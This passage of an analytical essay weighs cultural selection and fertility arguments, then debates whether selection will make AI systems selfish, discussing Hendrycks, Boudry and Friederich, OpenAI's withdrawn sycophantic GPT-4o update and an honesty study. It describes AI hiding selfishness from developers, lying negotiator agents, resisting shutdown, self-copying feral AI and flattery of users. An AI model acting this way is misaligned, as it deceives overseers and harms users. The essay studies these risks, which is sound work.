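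Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful in *Liberalism Forever*, arguing that pessimists underestimate how often liberal institutions have steered societies past predicted crises. They defend markets and democracy as the best way to govern even a future transformed by AI. Past resilience is some evidence for this, but liberal states survived those crises while they still needed their citizens as workers and soldiers. Their record is little evidence of how they would fare without that need.

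### Insight, self-interest or prosperity

Over the same two centuries, many societies came to condemn slavery, torture and the subjection of women. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that people in different cultures moved towards these liberal values because they gradually recognised them as correct. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, thinks two other causes are enough to explain the change: many people stand to gain from liberal rules, and richer societies suppress violence better and make it easier for people to empathise with one another.

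None of these explanations fits British abolition well. Self-interest explains why enslaved people wanted freedom, but not why the Sheffield cutlers were willing to lose business for abolition. Prosperity and empathy explain more, although many abolitionists seem to have been moved more by fear for England's soul than by sympathy for Africans. Insight alone wasn't enough, because Britons recognised slavery as wrong decades before they acted against it.

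The explanations can also overlap. Prosperity may give people the schooling and leisure to notice that an argument for slavery is bad. Cofnas concludes that the convergence on liberalism supports neither side in the dispute over whether objective moral truths exist. The explanations still differ in practice. If liberal values spread mainly because they served people's interests in industrial societies, they should weaken when those interests change, whereas people who hold them for good reasons might keep them longer.

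### How much help choice needed

Choice alone has a poor record in these cases. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson estimated that some 300,000 Britons gave up West Indian sugar in the early 1790s, but the slave trade continued. The pledge associations against foot-binding had better prospects because each family would gain from the new convention once enough others had joined. A planter who freed his slaves, by contrast, would still be competing with planters who had not.

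Choice backed by power did override competition. Britain kept up its abolition campaign while Cuban and Brazilian planters grew rich on slave labour. But it could do so only because it was wealthy enough to lose much of its sugar trade and strong enough to send warships into Brazilian harbours. A powerful state can enforce the opposite choice equally well, as France did when Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies.

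When human choice and competition favor the same value, its spread may not show how much people would give up for it. Industrial countries may have kept democracy because their citizens were devoted to it or because it suited an economy that needed educated workers. As long as both are true, we can't tell from these countries' history which mattered more.

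## Whether chosen values last when they lower birth rates

Britain could afford abolition because the yearly loss did not build up. A value that lowers birth rates causes a loss that does, since each generation of believers has fewer children to teach. The economist Robin Hanson thinks many modern values lower birth rates, and that societies that seem to have escaped selection have only postponed it.

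### Hanson's premises

Hanson, in *Our Big Oops*, compares cultural change to driving. A driver stays on the road only if the car is slow enough, the road smooth enough and the steering quick enough. Hanson attributes human success to natural selection acting on behaviour that people copy from one another, and he thinks that process has lost its steering. His argument has five premises:

1. Cultures improve only if there is enough variety among them, and enough selection between them, to keep up with changes in the world and in the cultures themselves.
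2. Variety has collapsed. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture that elites share across the world.
3. Selection has weakened. War, famine and disease used to destroy cultures that went wrong, and their neighbours took over. Thanks to peace, wealth and better health, cultures now hardly ever die.
4. The world changes faster. Three centuries ago the human population took about a thousand years to double, whereas the world economy now doubles in less than twenty.
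5. Activists change values for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. Peasants resisted such changes, but modern societies treat the people who push for them as heroes.

Hanson concludes that values may have been drifting for a long time into forms that cannot last. He applies the argument to norms that are hard to change single-handedly, and exempts technology and business methods, which one person or firm can vary alone.

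The third premise depends on a doubtful claim about the past. Hanson writes that neighbours quickly replaced a peasant culture that went wrong, but the estimates by Soltis and his co-authors for New Guinea suggest that replacement takes many centuries. If selection was usually that slow, it may never have steered cultures as closely as Hanson supposes. Imitation of successful neighbours could have changed cultures faster, but people still imitate each other, so that process may still be at work.

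Some of Hanson's readers also doubt the second premise, because online communities seem to be making cultures more varied again. He answers that recent differences are much shallower than those of long ago.

### What Hanson calls drift

Drift usually means change that selection doesn't direct. Hanson uses "cultural drift" for any change that natural selection neither drives nor corrects, even if people caused it on purpose. A campaign that persuades a country to free its slaves would count as drift if its success had nothing to do with survival.

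The drift he describes can also have a direction. He thinks selection once turned foragers into farmers by favouring hard work, self-control, religion and large families. Now that this pressure has eased, he expects people to move back towards forager habits, with more leisure, travel and democracy and fewer children.

Several readers have objected that a change with a steady direction is not drift. Hanson replied that if selection was holding a norm in place against people's inclinations, people will follow those inclinations once selection stops. That process is coherent, but people's preferences set its direction. Much of what Hanson calls drift is therefore selection by choice, and the part where activists invent new values belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

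In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson proposes a mechanism closer to ordinary drift. He argues that modern people hold their values more abstractly than their ancestors did. They are less willing to perform a ritual without knowing its purpose, and many have exchanged religions with specific claims for ideologies with general goals. Abstract values are harder to copy because children have to infer them from what adults do, and two children may infer different things. A young hunter who averages the designs of three men's arrows can cancel out some of their errors. But Hanson thinks people take many of their values from the same few famous films, songs and historical events, so a whole society can make the same error together. He offers no measurements of the size of these errors.

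### Fertility as the main remaining pressure

Hanson's main example is low fertility, a low average number of children per woman. He calls differential fertility "our main remaining cultural selection pressure" and thinks it takes centuries to act. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to slow to a stop. Insular religious groups that double every twenty years would then dominate the world within a few centuries, as Christians came to dominate the Roman Empire.

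One reader objected that this confuses the reproduction of people with the reproduction of ideas. Slavery, for instance, lost its support without slaveholders dying out. The objection is sound over the short term, since fertility is clearly not the main influence on which values spread from one decade to the next. But fertility could still be the main impersonal pressure on whole cultures, now that conquest rarely destroys them.

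Hanson's usual examples of fertile groups are the Amish and the Haredim. The Amish are Christian communities in North America who travel by horse and buggy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that they numbered 421,200 in June 2026, up 32 per cent since 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of them join the church as young adults. The director of the college's research centre on the Amish gave somewhat higher figures to WYSO (2024), an Ohio radio station, saying that families have six to seven children and nearly 90 per cent of the children join.

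The college says the Amish population doubles about every twenty years. After three centuries at that rate, or fifteen doublings, there would be nearly 14 billion Amish. But by the college's estimates, the population grew only about 2.5 per cent in the latest year, which implies a doubling time of 28 years. At that rate, there would be about 680 million Amish after three centuries, a twentieth as many. A single year's estimate may be misleading, but a projection this sensitive to the growth rate is of little use for predicting the Amish population in 2326.

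The Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews whose communities in Israel keep largely apart from the rest of society. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) estimates from government records that they number 1.31 million, or 12.9 per cent of Israel's population. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts their number at 1.45 million, growing by about 4.2 per cent a year.

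Haredi fertility is high but falling. Cahaner and Malach report a drop from 7.5 births per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023, compared with 2.2 for other Jewish women in Israel. Regev and Miletzky put the current Haredi figure at 6.2, the lowest in forty years.

Leaving Haredi life seems to be getting more common. According to The Times of Israel's *Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle*, 12.5 per cent of Israelis born between 1997 and 2001 who grew up in Haredi homes no longer identify as Haredi, the highest figure in decades. Regev and Miletzky assume that 13.5 per cent of young Haredim leave and that 1.5 per cent of other young Jews join. Pew Research Center found that fewer than 1 per cent of Israeli Jews had grown up Haredi and left. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other rates of leaving because it is a share of all Israeli Jews, most of whom were never Haredi.

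### What happens when children leave

Regev and Miletzky estimate that the Haredi population would grow by 3.85 per cent a year if nobody left or joined, and by 3.45 per cent once they count both. Holding each rate constant from 2025 to 2065 gives:

- nobody leaving or joining: 1.31 million × 1.0385⁴⁰ ≈ 5.9 million
- with people leaving and joining: 1.31 million × 1.0345⁴⁰ ≈ 5.1 million

Leaving therefore slows growth but comes nowhere near stopping it. Falling fertility could matter more. Regev and Miletzky project that if Haredi women had an average of 5 children over the period instead of 6.2, there would be only 3.8 million Haredim in 2065, making up 18 per cent of Israel's population instead of 23. Both shares are far below the 32 per cent in an earlier official projection. Even projections for 2050 differ, and The Times of Israel's *There is a need for a new, equitable social contract*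 cites one of 24.4 per cent and another of 22 per cent.

Forty years is too short to test whether such groups would come to dominate a society, but a model with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose an insular group is 1 per cent of a population. Its women have 5 children each and other women have 1.6, so each person in the group has 2.5 children, counting half of each child, and each outsider has 0.8. A share *q* of the group's children leave, and they have families as small as any outsider's. From one generation to the next:

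new group = 2.5(1 − *q*) × group

new outsiders = 0.8 × outsiders + 2.5*q* × group

| Children who leave | Group's share after 5 generations | Share the group approaches in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 100% |
| 15% | 49% | 78% |
| 50% | 7% | 26% |

When half the children leave, the group keeps growing but never becomes a majority, because those who leave add to the number of outsiders. With these birth rates, the group always stays a minority if more than 34 per cent leave. The Amish and the Haredim lose well under that share, so losses at today's rates would delay Hanson's outcome but not prevent it. But if the group's fertility also fell to 2.5, it would need about 21 generations, or more than 500 years, to reach half the population, even if only 15 per cent left.

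The model assumes that rates stay the same for centuries, but they could rise or fall. Communities that keep more of their children grow faster, so selection may favour those best at preventing people from leaving. But the groups themselves may change. A reader of *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggested that as the Amish grow, some will rediscover liberal values, split off and become the new majority. In that case, the descendants of the Amish could take over the world without spreading Amish values.

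Growth may also remove some of the conditions that made it possible. Cahaner and Malach report that the number of Haredi men in full-time religious study rose by 83 per cent between 2013 and 2023, probably because state support increased. Other Israelis can help support a seventh of the population much more easily than half of it. When a reader said such groups depend on their host societies, Hanson replied that both groups had existed long before their neighbours became rich, though they lived less well. This answers the claim that they could not survive alone, but on their own they might not have six children per family.

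Hanson concedes that his projection is naive and says he never meant that it was very likely, but he thinks it is more likely than any other specific scenario. Even if he is right, it could still be improbable, because many other detailed scenarios are possible for the next three centuries.

### People may be getting what they want

The decline of old norms may be an improvement. A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* pointed out that most people in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land. Many people today would think their descendants worse off if they had kept those values. Likewise, people may want smaller families now that women have other opportunities and contraception works.

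Regev and Miletzky's explanation of falling Haredi fertility only partly supports this view. They mention women's entry into more demanding professions and women's growing awareness of their own well-being, which look like reasons for choosing fewer children. But they also mention the rising cost of living, and a couple who want six children but can afford only four have not rejected the old norm. As with the students who used TikTok, we would have to ask what people would choose if everyone's circumstances changed together.

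Hanson replies that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through a long line of descendants needs values that keep the line going. His argument does not depend on whether people are content, and it is hard to dispute for humanity as a whole, because nobody would be left to hold any values if every group stayed below replacement fertility for long enough.

The reply is weaker for a single culture, because values can outlive the families that hold them, as the childless schoolteacher's do. In the model, when 15 per cent of the insular group's children leave, the outsiders settle at 22 per cent of a growing population, even though they always have too few children to replace themselves. Their values can last indefinitely as long as other people's children keep adopting them.

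*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks for whom drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture whose members have too few children, selection is working as it should, and the loss matters only to people who value what is lost. Hanson agreed that this loss was his concern. He compared such people to Romans who loved their culture and had reason to prevent a Christian one from replacing it, and added that the fall of such a global culture would do widespread damage. His argument is therefore a warning to people who already value things like open inquiry, and gives no reason to prefer whatever survives.

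*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay, finds it circular that people want to preserve parts of their culture in defiance of selection when that same defiance is supposed to be destroying the culture. A society could avoid this problem by keeping open inquiry and changing only the norms that hold down births. The practical problem is harder. The essay considers subsidising new communities with unusual customs, but doubts that this would help unless they were very insular, since their children would otherwise join the mainstream. Hanson thinks a return of poverty, war and disease might restore selection, though the harm would obviously be severe.

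### Which changes escape selection

Hanson has not shown which modern values are maladaptive. Besides low fertility, he suspects that rising mental illness, drug addiction, overcomplicated laws and excessive spending on education and medicine are maladaptive. These may be bad, but he gives no evidence that cultures with more of them fail to last. He replies to such complaints that changes selection does not constrain are harmful on average, though it is much harder to say which ones are harmful.

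That would be a strong argument if the changes were random, because a random change to something that works usually makes it worse. But activists don't choose causes at random, and some norms change in response to changed circumstances. Strict rules about chastity, for instance, had more practical use before reliable contraception. Campbell's doubts about foresight do give Hanson some support, since nobody can test in advance what a new norm will do over several generations.

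Hanson's forecast of stalled innovation is also uncertain. It relies on economic models in which a shrinking population produces fewer new ideas. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that Charles Jones, the economist behind one of these models, said his results were not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson think schools and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, though he doubts it will arrive in time.

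### Replaced selection or borrowed time

If choice has replaced selection, people should be able to raise birth rates when they decide low ones are a problem, without giving up their other values. High-fertility groups should also lose their advantage as their members gain more alternatives, either because more children leave or because those who stay have smaller families. As with wealth in Brandon's example, large families will fail to spread their values if each generation wants fewer children than the last.

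If chosen values that lower birth rates can last only temporarily, low-fertility societies should keep shrinking even after they try to recover, while insular groups should maintain their birth rates and retain their children as the groups grow. The best evidence would come from following families over several generations to see how many children each generation has and how many of those children keep their grandparents' values. It would also help to know whether large families persist in communities that become too big to live apart or rely on outside support. Haredi fertility has fallen for two decades and more young people are leaving, but Regev and Miletzky estimate that the population still doubles about every twenty years.

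## The argument that natural selection will make AI selfish

Insular religious groups would need centuries to overtake their neighbours because children take decades to grow up. A company can copy an AI system in minutes and replace it within months, so selection among AI systems could act much faster. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that it will also tend to make them selfish. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the present debate began with his paper. One of his main critics, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, calls it seminal in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

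### Hendrycks's four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems vary, people copy them, and some spread more than others.
2. Competition between firms and between states weakens people's deliberate control over which systems spread.
3. Selection tends to produce selfish agents.
4. The conditions that favour altruism in nature are missing between AIs and humans.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic systems, but he expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

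The premise about variation and copying applies Lewontin's conditions. Armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI, so they will use different systems. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions or reuse their designs and training data. Some systems then spread further because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to do without. Hendrycks makes the same point about web browsers. Google's Chrome spread while Microsoft's Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome.

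To show how competition weakens control, Hendrycks imagines companies that give their AI agents goals along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. That agent can do everything its law-abiding rival can, plus some profitable things the rival can't, so it will tend to do better. Companies can also save money by no longer checking their agents' decisions.

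Hendrycks thinks developers have been giving up control for decades. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since turned to systems that learn for themselves. These systems perform better, but even their makers do not fully understand them.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. When a male lion kills another male's cubs, their mother becomes ready to mate sooner, so he will have more cubs of his own. A gene for sparing all cubs would soon die out. Similarly, an AI system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to.

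This definition is very broad. Hendrycks also counts a system as selfish if it is so charming that users grow attached to it, or if it takes over a task and puts someone out of work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts systems that help people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand.

Nature also produces altruism, but Hendrycks argues that its usual causes would not make AIs kind to humans. One of those causes is kinship. Natural selection can favour helping a relative if

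r × B > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely the two are related. For a brother, r is one half, so selection can favour help that costs 3 and brings him 10, since half of 10 is more than 3. Between an AI and a human, r is effectively zero, so no benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks states the inequality incorrectly, but this doesn't affect his point.)

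Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer. People often cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, and AIs far more capable than we are might have as little reason to cooperate with us. Competition between groups wouldn't help either, because a group of AIs would do better without human members who contributed nothing. Moral reasoning might help, but only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and AIs act on them. Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all four conditions being met.

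### Breeding and blind selection

In 2024, Boudry published a reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, with Simon Friederich, a philosopher who was more worried about AI than Boudry was. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that breeding does too. In this minimal sense of "natural selection", it makes no difference whether a farmer or a hard winter determines which sheep have lambs. But Hendrycks bases his prediction of selfishness on lions, cuckoos and other wild animals, which evolved by blind selection, with nobody choosing the outcome. Boudry and Friederich object that he has moved from the minimal sense to the blind one, and that only blind selection gives a reason to expect selfishness.

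Hendrycks explained in an appendix why he ignored the distinction between artificial and natural selection. One of his reasons was that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection takes place, but they think it is crucial to what selection produces.

Their main example is dogs, which meet Lewontin's conditions. But breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. The result is the opposite of selfishness in the ordinary sense. Other breeders, who wanted dogs for fighting, produced aggressive breeds.

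A cocker spaniel's genes could still be called selfish because they spread by making the dog appealing to people. Boudry and Friederich think this description isn't strictly wrong, but is misleading when we already know that people did the selecting. Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness has the same problem. A charming chatbot may be selfish only in the sense that a spaniel's genes are, which gives us no reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

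Hendrycks also writes that because Lewontin's conditions guarantee evolution, the only open question is how intense the selection pressure will be. The example of dogs shows why this is wrong, since more intense selection for meekness would just produce meeker dogs.

House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich considered AI systems still very much domesticated, because people decided which ones to develop, release and withdraw. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, for example, did not produce its successor by competing with other models in the wild.

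In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular summary of the reply, Boudry (2025) admits that breeding has changed animals only superficially. Cattle still kick and struggle when distressed, because thousands of years of domestication have not removed their wild ancestors' survival instinct. AI systems have no wild ancestors, which should make them easier to domesticate. But language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of selfishness, so they may not start out neutral.

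### What breeders can get wrong

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An army that wants AI weapons will keep the deadliest ones. These would count as domesticated because the army controls which designs continue, yet they could kill a great many people without being selfish.

Breeders may also not know what they are selecting. Hendrycks illustrates this with a story about a dog in Paris that got a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog went on rescuing children and getting steaks until people realised that it was pushing the children in. Hendrycks worries that people who train AI make a similar mistake when they reward answers they believe to be true, because a system may learn to tell them what they expect to hear.

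Such mistakes are harder to notice when developers don't understand how their systems work. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders were in the same position for most of history. They knew nothing about DNA, and their experiments sometimes went wrong, such as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. But they still chose plants for human purposes, so their ignorance didn't make the selection blind.

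That is a good answer as long as breeders can see the results. A farmer finds out about a poisonous potato when somebody falls ill, but people can't select against a harmful trait in an AI system if they never detect the harm. A hidden trait isn't necessarily selfish, however, and selfishness would spread unnoticed only if it also helped the system succeed, for example by raising its owner's profits.

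A system may also appear to meet people's criteria without meeting them. Hendrycks argues that a selfish system might understand what people are selecting for and hide its selfishness until it could safely act on it. Such systems would become more common, because people would have less reason to switch them off.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have selfish motives to hide only if it were already selfish, so this objection may be circular. They add that a truly Darwinian process would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and acting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

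The charge of circularity works against using deception to explain how selfishness first arose, but it is weaker against a claim about how selfishness spreads. Selection never explains how a variant first appears, and a few selfish systems could arise by accident or by learning from human writing. We can then say without circularity that they would become more common if deception made people less likely to switch them off. Whether developers would keep missing the deception, generation after generation, is an empirical question. Hendrycks gives examples of deception by people, animals and a game-playing AI, but these don't show that developers would.

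### When the breeders compete

Hendrycks argues that most choices about AI are "a function of competition". This gives him a better reason for ignoring the distinction between artificial and natural selection than its unimportance in biology. A firm may want a safer system but pick a more profitable one because its rivals will. The firm is then in the same position as the two grocers who opened on Sundays.

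People can therefore do all the selecting without choosing the trait that spreads. Suppose two companies sell AI agents that negotiate contracts. One agent never lies, and the other lies whenever nobody can check. Customers look only at how much money each agent saves them, and most buy the one that lies because it saves them more. Lying then spreads even though none of the customers wanted an agent that lies.

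This selection is impersonal, as selection for honest shops is impersonal when customers only want cheap flour. But it isn't blind like selection among lions, since every customer has foresight and a purpose. Boudry and Friederich contrast blind selection with intelligent guidance, which makes it easy to overlook cases where people select for profit and get dishonesty along with it.

They do consider markets, and answer that some dangerous technologies have become safer despite competition. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although some critics had predicted that competition would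 erode its safety.

Neither case shows that competition is enough by itself. Hendrycks also discusses aviation, but he uses it to argue for regulation. The American regulator has to approve new aircraft designs before they enter service, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over two decades. He adds that aviation rules are "written in blood", because they often follow fatal accidents. Boudry credits nuclear safety mostly to public fear of radiation and the strict rules that came with it, apart from the technology itself. In both industries, people used law to enforce their preference for safety, much as the village could use a fine to enforce its day of rest.

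Plane crashes are also hard to hide, and they kill the airline's own customers. By contrast, an AI negotiator that lies harms the people on the other side of the contract, who didn't choose the AI and may never find out that it lied.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also differs from a nuclear reactor in having far more uses. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI might do harm. Boudry and Friederich accept that this could make AI harder to regulate. But they don't think it would make AI selfish, because they expect so many uses to lead to many kinds of testing, which would give people more chances to select against bad conduct.

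Competition between states is a harder case, because no regulator can force them all to comply. Boudry argues that even hostile governments would not want AI that might turn on its makers. They may still accept that risk. Hendrycks imagines leaders at war who are certain to lose unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, which they think carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the weapons.

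Suppose that leaders facing certain defeat could use autonomous weapons, with a 10% chance of losing control of them and an even chance of winning if they kept control. If defeat counts as a loss of 1 and losing control as a loss of L, the leaders' average loss is 1 if they refuse autonomy and 0.1L + 0.9 × 0.5 if they grant it. Granting autonomy therefore has the lower average loss unless losing control is more than 5.5 times as bad as defeat. Losing control could easily be much worse than that, but the leaders may not weigh it properly. The example supports the premise that competition weakens control, but it doesn't show that the weapons would be selfish, since an ordinary malfunction could cause the same disaster.

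### AI that goes feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one possible future, in which AI systems go feral, and they think it could be a grave danger. Domesticated animals go feral when they escape human control and choose their own mates again. AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could favour systems that seek dominance and resist reprogramming.

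Natural selection among AI systems could begin through human error or because somebody arranged it. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined the military breeding the "ultimate soldier" in a walled park, where robots fight for control of the factory that makes new robots. People would set up the contest, but they would not pick the winners.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent systems would leave their evolution to blind selection, even if they escaped human control, because they could plan their successors. They see this as continuing a trend in which intelligence has taken over from natural selection, and they point to falling birth and death rates in rich countries as part of it. Hanson would answer that low birth rates have only postponed selection. AI systems that planned their successors could also still compete with one another for resources, just as societies that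 choose their own institutions do.

It may also be hard to tell when a system has stopped being domesticated. Hendrycks points out that people could come to depend so heavily on an AI system that they couldn't withdraw it, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one. If a power company can't run its grid without a particular system, its managers may have the legal right to replace the system but no practical way of doing so.

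### Cowen's demand for a model

Hendrycks made his case without a formal model. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in April 2023, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and he thought such an extreme conclusion needed a model with at least two simple assumptions.

Cowen gave two reasons to doubt that natural selection will make AI selfish. The first is that people will, at least in the early days, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He doubted that everyone wants a ruthless assistant, since he doesn't look for ruthless employees himself. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which economists study as a way to get someone to act in another person's interest when the two have different interests. If AIs shirked altogether under such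 contracts, people might stop investing in them. The contracts work only while AIs value what people can offer and can't simply take it, and Cowen claimed they would work only for an early period.

The negotiating agents can serve as a very simple model of the first assumption. Suppose that lying multiplies an agent's rate of spread by (1 + g) each round, and that people detect and drop a share d of the liars. Liars become more common only if

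(1 + g)(1 − d) > 1

If g is 0.10, people have to catch more than about 9 per cent of the liars each round to stop them from spreading. Suppose liars start as 1 per cent of all agents. If people catch 5 per cent of them each round, liars make up 45 per cent of agents after 100 rounds, but if people catch 15 per cent, liars almost disappear. These numbers are invented, but the outcome clearly depends on how much of an advantage selfish conduct gives and how often people detect it, and Hendrycks estimated neither.

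Hendrycks argues that many generations of AI could pass within minutes, in which case even a small advantage would soon be decisive. But nobody can review a new version every few seconds, so selection can't go that fast as long as people approve each version before it spreads. Extreme speed is therefore a danger mainly if AI escapes human control or people stop checking new versions.

### Selection for usefulness

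In August 2026, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel went further than Cowen, arguing in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive. Living things must maintain themselves or die, so natural selection gave them drives towards food and away from danger. Campbell's vicarious selectors, such as the aversion to bitter tastes, guide those drives. A language model has no such drives, because data centre staff and equipment keep it running and its goals come from its users.

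Heylighen therefore expects language models to be "sycophantic", meaning that they slavishly please their users. He thinks this can be harmful, and cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people's unhealthy thinking and the people developed psychosis or killed themselves.

Hendrycks would probably call the same flattering chatbot selfish, because flattery helps it spread while harming its users. The two descriptions are compatible, because a chatbot's behaviour can help it spread and hurt some of its users even if it has no goals of its own, and its makers may still be able to retrain it.

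Heylighen and Hendrycks disagree more substantially about whether selection for usefulness could lead to power-seeking. Heylighen sees nothing in the selection or training of AI that would produce a desire for control. Hendrycks argues that a system with more influence and resources will be better at achieving its creator's goals, so people may favour systems that seek power. Heylighen's argument is most convincing for a language model that only answers prompts. But an agent that works alone on a long task might finish it more reliably if it can avoid being switched off and get more computing power.

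Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to survive and gain resources. It doesn't depend on natural selection, and Boudry and Friederich leave it out of their reply. Boudry later discussed it in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), where he called Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures but said that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Heylighen rejects it, arguing that no computer could calculate the value of every possible outcome in the real world. But an agent wouldn't need to do that to work out that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off.

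### Which premises survive

The argument's premise that selection tends to produce selfish agents does not hold in general, because selection by choice favours what the choosers want and can recognise, which may be meekness or aggression. A narrower claim holds for impersonal selection, which will favour selfish conduct where it helps an agent survive and spread.

The premise that AI systems vary, get copied and differ in success still holds, and Boudry and Friederich accept it. The usual causes of altruism may well also be missing between AIs and humans, but this matters less while people do the selecting. Spaniels, for example, are friendly to people despite not being related to them, because people bred them to be.

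The distinction also doesn't refute the premise that competition weakens deliberate control, on which Hendrycks's conclusion now mainly depends. If companies and states compete so hard that they can reward only performance, people may keep choosing AI systems while impersonal pressures determine how those systems behave. Hendrycks thinks unprecedented cooperation between companies and between countries could remove the pressure. His critics have also changed their views somewhat. According to Boudry, Friederich now worries less that evolution will make AI selfish but still fears other catastrophes, while Boudry himself takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously than he used to.

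## What people and companies select for in AI systems

People still select today's AI systems much as breeders select domesticated animals, but they can reward only the traits they notice. This selection happens at four stages, and people notice different traits at each.

| Stage | Who chooses | What they can observe | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, and the people or programs that score answers | Scores for individual answers | Why an answer scored well |
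| Release | Company managers | Test results, testers' impressions, small trials with users | Traits nobody tests for |
| Purchase and use | Consumers, firms, armed forces | Price, speed, tone, apparent usefulness | Errors they can't check, slow effects on themselves, harm to others |
| Regulation | Legislators, courts, agencies | Company reports, outside tests, past harm | Whatever companies keep to themselves |

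In training, the variants are mostly answers. A person or program scores several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the highest-scoring ones. At release, managers choose among whole models, and buyers then choose among rival companies' products.

For now, companies and their customers do most of the selecting, and regulators usually act last. American law already forbids deceptive selling, and Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models but has no power to block a release.

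### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why neither training nor the release process stopped this.

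OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

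- frank answer: 1 − 0.6*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The frank answer scores higher when *w* is below about 0.44. Raising *w* from 0.40 to 0.50 therefore puts the flattering answer ahead, even though accuracy still counts for half the score and nobody decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI's managers could still have stopped the update before release. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it, and the managers relied on the users' approval and released the update.

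OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over problems such as deception even when user trials go well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a line the programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted. OpenAI also said there that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a mistake at this stage reaches many people.

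OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong in training is an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up data. Its account of the release decision is easier to believe because it makes the managers look bad. OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly, but the flattery was blatant enough to notice over a weekend, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

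### Models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. The study used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

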